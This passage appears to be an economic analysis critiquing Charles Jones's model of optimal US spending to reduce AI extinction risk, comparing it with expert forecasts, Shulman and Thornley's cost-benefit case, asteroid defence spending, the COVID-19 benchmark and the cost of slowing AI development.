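The baseline answer fails the simple test behind Jones's $100,000 figure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 per person, while the 0.33 percentage point reduction in risk is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The mismatch appears to come from the model's units. One unit of income covers a ten-year period, and Jones treats a single year's GDP as a tenth of a unit. But he enters the value of life as 180 single years of consumption. The model therefore compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the equivalent of one year's sacrifice. Solving the equation with his inputs reproduces his 15.8% exactly, so no other assumption explains the gap.

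If the full cost counts, *T* drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes roughly ξ × *W* < 1. At the baseline the left side is only 0.3. Without the approximation, the first dollar returns about 42 cents, and the best spending is zero. The answer then depends heavily on the risk:

| Extinction risk over ten years | Best share of GDP each year, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years of cost counted |
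|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the other inputs at their baseline values, any spending is justified only if the risk is above about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, some spending would still be justified in only about one in six runs of the main simulation, compared with the two in three that Jones reports. Adding his modest concern for future generations to the 1% baseline would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year.

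The August 2025 slides have the same equation and results. Jones's conclusions were also the same in January 2026, when he told Stanford's business school that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

That claim may still be true, because the corrected model understates the benefit of small budgets. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth. Real programmes usually start with the cheapest and most promising work, and little of that work has been done so far. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year.

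A break-even calculation does not require guessing a formula. Removing a 1% risk to 330 million Americans is worth $33 trillion at a constant price. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion, so it would have to eliminate a little over 9% of that risk to break even. Jones's slides also describe a smaller sum, $100 billion, as easy to justify. Spending that much would have to avert 10,000 expected deaths, which means cutting the risk by 3 in 100,000. A $1 billion programme would have to cut it by 3 in 10 million. Nobody can verify a change that small, but it is much easier to believe that $1 billion of good research would achieve it than that $3.1 trillion would remove over 9% of the risk.

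### What the money would buy

Jones's formula rules out the possibility that spending increases AI risk. Many people who work on this risk accuse others in the field of having increased it, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* feared that spending $100 billion a year could do net harm. This is only one person's opinion, but a large research budget could plausibly speed up AI development, since safety research requires much of the same expertise.

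Jones leaves open what the money should pay for. In his slides he suggests slowing down while investing in safety research, concentrating on narrow uses of AI such as medicine, and funding research with a tax on the specialised chips that AI runs on. He described the race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory continues because it expects its rivals to continue regardless. A laboratory that slowed down, like a person who takes precautions in an epidemic, would bear the burden while everyone else shared the benefit.

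Slowing AI development is the closest parallel to social distancing, because most of its cost would be lost output rather than research spending. The model leaves out that cost because it takes the arrival of AI as given. Jones had weighed AI's benefits against its risk in 2024, when he asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. With log utility (γ = 1) they would accept a 33% risk, but with γ at 2 or 3 they would accept at most 2%. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even people with γ = 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. Slowing AI could therefore do great harm if it also delayed those cures, and the harm would fall on the same people the delay was meant to protect.

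### Where the 1% comes from

Jones calls his range of 0% to 2% relatively conservative, though he did not estimate it from data. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and then uses lower numbers. The abstract of his published chapter also lengthens the period of risk from "over the next decade" to "the next decade or two".

The event in the survey differs from the event in the model. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one survey question, about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question had no deadline, and it included outcomes in which people stay alive but lose control of their future, which the VSL doesn't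 cover.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains newer forecasts with fixed dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The medians, listed below with estimates by individual researchers, come from a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr relayed in September 2026.

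| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | No deadline | 10–25% |
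| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No deadline | About 50% |

Amodei's range is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave his figure in September 2026 after a colleague resigned in protest. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he was giving his personal view, not the company's, and added that the risk from present models was low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes Irving's estimate and a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

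Jones's 1% is not conservative by the panel's numbers. Interpolating linearly between the experts' medians for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 0.8% chance of such a catastrophe over the next ten years. An American's risk of dying in one would be 0.8% if every such catastrophe killed everyone, and 0.08% if it killed only a tenth of people. The lower figure is roughly the level at which optimal spending in Jones's equation is zero. For superforecasters, the range is about 0.03% to 0.3%. Both groups roughly doubled their probabilities when the institute asked them to assume rapid progress in AI.

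Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk within a decade has the opposite effect, and would make it worthwhile to spend about 16% of GDP a year even with the full cost counted. Depending on the forecast used, worthwhile spending therefore ranges from nothing to several times what the United States spends on defence.

Collecting more opinions won't necessarily narrow the range of estimates. Attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, three times the researchers' mean, probably because worried people are more likely to attend. Estimates from the 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) varied much less than those of human experts, but the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so the similarity of their estimates adds little independent evidence.

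International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, which is a reason not to multiply such an estimate by $10 million at all. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University gave a reason for a lower estimate. He doubted that an engineered virus, one of the usual routes to extinction, would work, because making one takes a long series of delicate laboratory steps that would probably fail.

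The Imperial team also had to guess in March 2020, but they had data on early cases from China, and within weeks antibody surveys provided evidence to correct their estimate of the death rate. People forecasting extinction won't get such evidence in time to use it.

### Shulman and Thornley's ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimate the total cost of a list of particular measures and check whether those measures pass the test that US agencies apply to any safety rule, rather than looking for the best share of GDP to spend.

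They begin with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so an American's risk of dying in one this decade is about 1%. This figure is close to Jones's baseline, but it includes nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

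Their measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they claim, lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points, which averts 181,500 expected deaths.
2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
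3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The measures' benefits exceed their costs by $246 billion, and about 80% of the benefits go to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

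The non-marginal objection barely affects this calculation, since the cost is about $1,200 per American over a decade. The value assigned to a life-year matters more. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, the cautious version is worth $412 billion and only just passes the cost-benefit test. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, it would be worth half that and fail, although the two authors believe that many of the individual measures would still pass.

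As in Jones's model, the weakest input is effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. That may well be right, but they argue only that it is plausible. Their figure, though cautious by their standards, is also more than 20 times the reduction in Jones's baseline, where $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 points. This difference explains why their measures pass a cost-benefit test while his baseline spending, with its full cost counted, does not.

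Very little of the $400 billion is for AI. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, most of it for protective equipment, vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the decade, or at most $1 billion a year, compared with $310 billion a year under Jones's 1% of GDP. At the same cautious prices, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

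Neither paper relies on the welfare of future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on the enormous value of future lives would demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. They would count concern for the future only as far as citizens are willing to pay for it. If each American would pay $5 a year, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild.

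They also use COVID-19 to measure damage rather than what people will pay for safety. One estimate puts the pandemic's total cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the annual chance is around 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. Their proposed pandemic measures cost less than that, so the measures could pay for themselves without any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. The AI measures on their list have no comparable past disaster to base such a calculation on.

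## Objections to pricing extinction risk from pandemic spending

In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk. But she doubts his two benchmarks, the VSL and the 4% of output that Americans gave up during the pandemic, because neither comes from a danger that could kill everyone. She compares what his method would recommend with what governments have already spent to reduce the risk of an asteroid impact, a danger to the whole human species.

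### Extinction as a sum of individual deaths

Jones values extinction as the sum of individual deaths, at $10 million each. Chevalier points out that what a society is willing to pay to avoid extinction may differ from this sum. It could be lower, and she notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad.

The price could also be higher. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that this could justify more caution about AI. Extinction would also prevent all future lives. But someone who cares only about her own survival is indifferent to how many others die with her, so the price is a reasonable measure of what people would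 pay for their own safety.

Chevalier also objects that a country can't keep the benefit of preventing extinction to itself. Someone who stays at home during an epidemic reduces her own risk more than other people's, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give its own citizens the first doses. If the United States stopped AI from killing everyone, about 96% of the people it saved would live in other countries.

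American spending to reduce extinction risk is worth as much to Americans even if it also saves foreigners, because Jones counts only American lives. But each government may wait for the others to pay, or may take risks that cancel out the reduction another country has paid for.

### The asteroid test

In 2005 Congress required NASA to find and track, by 2020, at least 90% of near-Earth objects measuring 140 metres or more, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015 with funding for a test mission called DART. In 2022 the mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier worked out what value per life would justify the cost:

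1. An asteroid that could end civilisation hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, and one that could devastate a city about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so the annual risk to the country is 1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000, or about 2.4 in a million.
2. She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk. Over the ten-year period that Jones uses, that is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000.
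3. Among 340 million people, the cut averts about 4,080 expected deaths.
4. At a cost of $3 billion, which she considers generous, each death averted costs about $735,000. She rounds this to $0.75 million.

Jones's corresponding value is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier acknowledges that several adjustments, such as including the continuing cost of monitoring, would raise her figure, but she thinks spending would probably still be low by the standard of the VSL.

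Chevalier's result depends so heavily on what NASA's work achieved that the same $3 billion can look far too small or far too large. Her calculation treats an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Without that assumption, the price rises to about $1.2 million per life. DART has shown only that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid of this smaller, city-destroying kind. If NASA has reduced only the risk from those asteroids, and a strike on the United States would kill a million people, the work averts five expected deaths in ten years, at $600 million each. A longer horizon would lower the price, since Chevalier assumes that the reduction in risk is permanent but counts only ten years of it.

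### Why spending on asteroids is low

Chevalier suggests that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. Alternatively, they may care a great deal about extinction but find it hard to judge such small probabilities. The polling evidence she cites favours the second explanation. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought the agency should not do it, although respondents did not have to give anything up to call it a priority.

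She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because voters can't judge whether a government is spending enough when the probability of disaster is subjective. When she wrote, Congress and the president had kept money for planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

Free-riding explains part of the international pattern. The European Space Agency spent about $398 million on Hera, a mission to inspect the asteroid that DART hit, and most other countries spend almost nothing. By Chevalier's estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States. Its VSL is also about half as high, so Europe and the United States fall short of the benchmark by a similar proportion. Free-riding is a weaker explanation for the American shortfall, because the $0.75 million figure already excludes the foreign lives the spending protects.

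A country's low spending doesn't show that it ought to spend so little, and Chevalier accepts that Jones may be right about how much a country ought to spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths. Agencies use the value of a statistical life partly to check whether a government is spending too little on safety, so they can't assume that existing budgets are correct.

Jones can't dismiss actual behaviour altogether, because the VSL comes from what people do. But a worker who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for an extra $1,000 is deciding about her own life and pay, so her choice is better evidence of her willingness to pay than a NASA budget she had almost no influence over. The same reasoning weakens Jones's pandemic benchmark. If low spending on asteroids doesn't show how much a society should spend on safety, neither does high spending on COVID-19.

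### The 4% and the 0.3%

Jones compares the 4% of output that Americans gave up with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. But that rate measures the deaths that occurred despite social distancing. The price of safety is the output given up divided by the deaths averted.

Using recorded deaths gives perverse results, because the more deaths distancing prevented, the smaller the risk the 4% appears to have addressed. If distancing had prevented every death, the recorded death rate would have been zero, and the same spending would appear to have addressed no risk.

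The two percentages also cover different periods. The 4% is the output lost at the height of the pandemic, but the 0.3% includes deaths over several years. Jones puts the death toll at 1.3 million Americans, which is closer to 0.4% of the population. The 356,000 deaths that Viscusi counted for 2020 are about 0.1%.

A rough calculation of the price per life uses the University of Wyoming projection that distancing would save 1.24 million lives. US output in 2019 was about $21.4 trillion, so

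4% × $21.4 trillion ÷ 1.24 million lives = about $0.7 million per life

This estimate divides a recorded loss by a projected number of lives, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Its closeness to Chevalier's figure for asteroids is a coincidence. The price would be even lower if some of the output would have been lost without distancing. It falls to about $370,000 if, as the Wyoming team assumed, a little under half would have been lost anyway. The price would be higher if distancing saved fewer lives than projected, or if it also counted the value of lost schooling and time with other people. Based on lost output alone, the price would reach $10 million if distancing had saved only about 86,000 people.

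At $0.7 million per life, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about $7,000 per American, rather than $100,000. Spread over ten years, that would justify spending about 0.8% of GDP a year, provided the spending removed the whole risk. A $1 billion programme would break even if it averted about 1,430 expected deaths, which means cutting the risk by about 4 in a million. Valuing lives at the price Americans apparently paid in the pandemic would therefore justify a modest research programme, but not Jones's 15.8% of GDP.

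Much of the economic loss also came from people choosing to avoid shops and restaurants, whether or not their state had issued an order. Their caution is evidence of what they would give up to protect themselves and the people they live with, but it is weak evidence of how much tax they would pay to protect everyone. Protecting everyone is the only option for extinction risk from AI, because nobody can lower their own risk by staying at home.

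Jones puts "spent" in quotation marks, writes that he does not want to dwell on the analogy, and notes that the pandemic was relatively short. He doubts in his introduction that 4% was the right amount, but in his conclusion he writes that it "made sense" to spend around that much. He makes a weaker claim in his interview with Gilson, where he says it is easy to justify spending a lot to avoid outcomes that kill people, whether or not the country spent the right amount.

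The benchmark also conflicts with Jones's earlier work. His consumption study with Hall and Klenow found that society would give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid the epidemic entirely, at a death rate of 0.44%. That is about seven times the 4% of output that Americans gave up, though they avoided only some of the deaths. The 4% is a poor guide to what safety is worth unless the method that Jones applies to AI overstates what people will pay.

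Rejecting the comparison doesn't change the results of the paper's AI model, because the 4% is not an input to it. But it removes the paper's only evidence that a society has ever paid this much to avoid a risk to its whole population.

### Measured risks and assumed ones

Researchers measured the death rate of COVID-19 within months, and they knew why distancing worked. Astronomers can measure asteroid risk too. The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose to 3% in February 2025, and more observations then ruled out the danger. NASA could also test its deflection method on a harmless asteroid.

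Neither kind of evidence exists for extinction caused by AI. Jones claims only that his cautious estimate of what spending achieves is plausible. Researchers can test whether a safety technique changes how a model behaves, but no experiment shows how much that change lowers the chance of extinction.

*The A.I. Dilemma* illustrates how much such guesses matter. In its simpler model, people should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. A year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, and its value rises as people get richer.

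If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the annual extinction risk is 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is ten. With log utility (γ = 1), people should then use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is five, which is below the threshold of six, so people should shut AI down immediately. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

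### Slowing AI development as a lockdown

Slowing AI development, like imposing a lockdown, hurts people mainly by making them forgo benefits, and *The A.I. Dilemma* counts those benefits. Its second model compares ordinary life, with 2% growth and a 1% annual death rate, to a world in which AI raises growth but first poses a one-time risk of killing everyone. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

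| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can bring only limited wellbeing, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives, by contrast, offset the risk of death directly, and an extra year of life keeps its value even when people are already rich.

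In this model, placing more weight on the future can make people less cautious. If AI halves the death rate and the planner hardly discounts future lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because many later generations also live longer. However, *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, finds that people would in some cases prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, according to a summary of the paper.

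A slowdown became a practical proposal in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei did not propose a halt to training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier.

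Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks this could greatly reduce the risk. Lockdowns similarly gave researchers time to develop treatments and vaccines. Delaying powerful AI is worth more if researchers make progress on safety in the meantime, because otherwise society bears the losses from the delay and then faces the same danger.

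Some companies might slow down on their own to protect their reputations or because their models have caused damage. An analyst should therefore judge a legal limit, like a lockdown order, only by the delay it adds beyond any voluntary slowdown.

### What a delay would cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the costs and benefits of these proposals. The nearest figure is for a fall in AI investment, not for a safety policy. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Neil Shearing of the consultancy Capital Economics expected such a fall to take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. He thought Taiwan and Korea would suffer more, because much of the hardware comes from abroad.

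US output is about $31 trillion, so 0.3% of it is $93 billion. At $10 million per life, a policy with that cost would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. At the pandemic price of $0.7 million per life, the policy would have to lower the risk by about 0.04 points.

The loss could be larger. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for half of the roughly 2% growth in the US economy over the past year. Losing all of that would cost about $310 billion in the first year, and more if output stayed lower afterwards. But Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, points out that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. Engineers who stop building data centres can build something else, while most waiters in a lockdown could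 not move to another restaurant.

These figures leave out benefits that would arrive later. Jones did not calculate the loss from a delay, but his second model can be extended to do so. Suppose that γ is 2 and that AI, once launched, raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate. While society waits, growth stays at 2% and 1% of people die each year. The table shows how far the risk has to fall during the delay for waiting to be worthwhile.

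| Extinction risk if launched now | Break-even risk after one year | Break-even risk after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36% | Not worthwhile even at zero risk |
| 2% | 1.38% | 0.76% |
| 5% | 4.44% | 3.88% |
| 10% | 9.54% | 9.08% |

Most of the harm from delaying AI is lost lives. If AI would halve the death rate, a one-year delay would result in the deaths of 0.5% of the population, or about 1.7 million Americans, which is more than COVID-19 killed in the United States. If AI raised only incomes, lowering extinction risk from 1% to 0.82% would justify a one-year delay.

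The table probably overstates the harm from Amodei's proposal. Everyone in Jones's model has the same number of years left, but people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old and would gain fewer years than the average person would lose in an extinction. The table also treats all the benefits as postponed for the whole delay, while Amodei expects progress to still seem fast. But he also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would make any real delay very harmful.

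Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends on the size of the risk. Amodei's lower estimate for a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 10%. If extinction were that likely, a two-year delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only a tenth of the risk. At Jones's figure of 1%, a two-year delay that postponed all the medical benefits would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* examined a six-month pause with different assumptions. In its model, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and the pause lowers the annual risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare by 3.27% in the most favourable case but lowers it by around 0.4% in most others. It helps only when further consumption keeps most of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. A correction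 in August 2025 reported an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected results include cases for pausing that were absent from the original.

Both 10% and 30% growth may be too optimistic. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4% to 5% more reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes scenarios ranging from a small boost in growth to growth more than seven times as fast as now, without predicting which is more likely.

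In Jones's second model with γ = 2, reducing AI-driven growth from 10% to 4.5% lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 2.9% if AI doesn't extend lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk falls only from 29% to 28%. Estimating the losses from a slowdown therefore depends more on forecasting medical progress than on forecasting GDP.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the danger as a fixed chance, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. Jones leaves this possibility out of his 2023 model, but says in his conclusion that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk can't be reduced any further.

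### When other countries keep going

A lockdown protected many of a country's own people even if its neighbours stayed open, but a country that slows its AI companies may gain little if others carry on, and it may lose its influence over how they build AI. President Trump said of Amodei's plan that "the only one that is happy about it is China", but China rejected it too. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to prevent it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

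Chevalier warns that poorer countries may be especially reluctant to slow AI development, because extra income is worth more to them. Jones's simpler model gives the same result. With γ at 2, growth of 10% and an annual risk of 2%, the average American would shut AI down at once. Someone who consumes half as much would use it for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. The exact gap is doubtful, because it relies on the utility function that Córdoba and colleagues criticised for valuing a poorer person's life too little. But a poorer country could value life more highly than that function implies and still prefer a faster pace than a rich one. If it can build powerful AI, people in the rich country share the risk.
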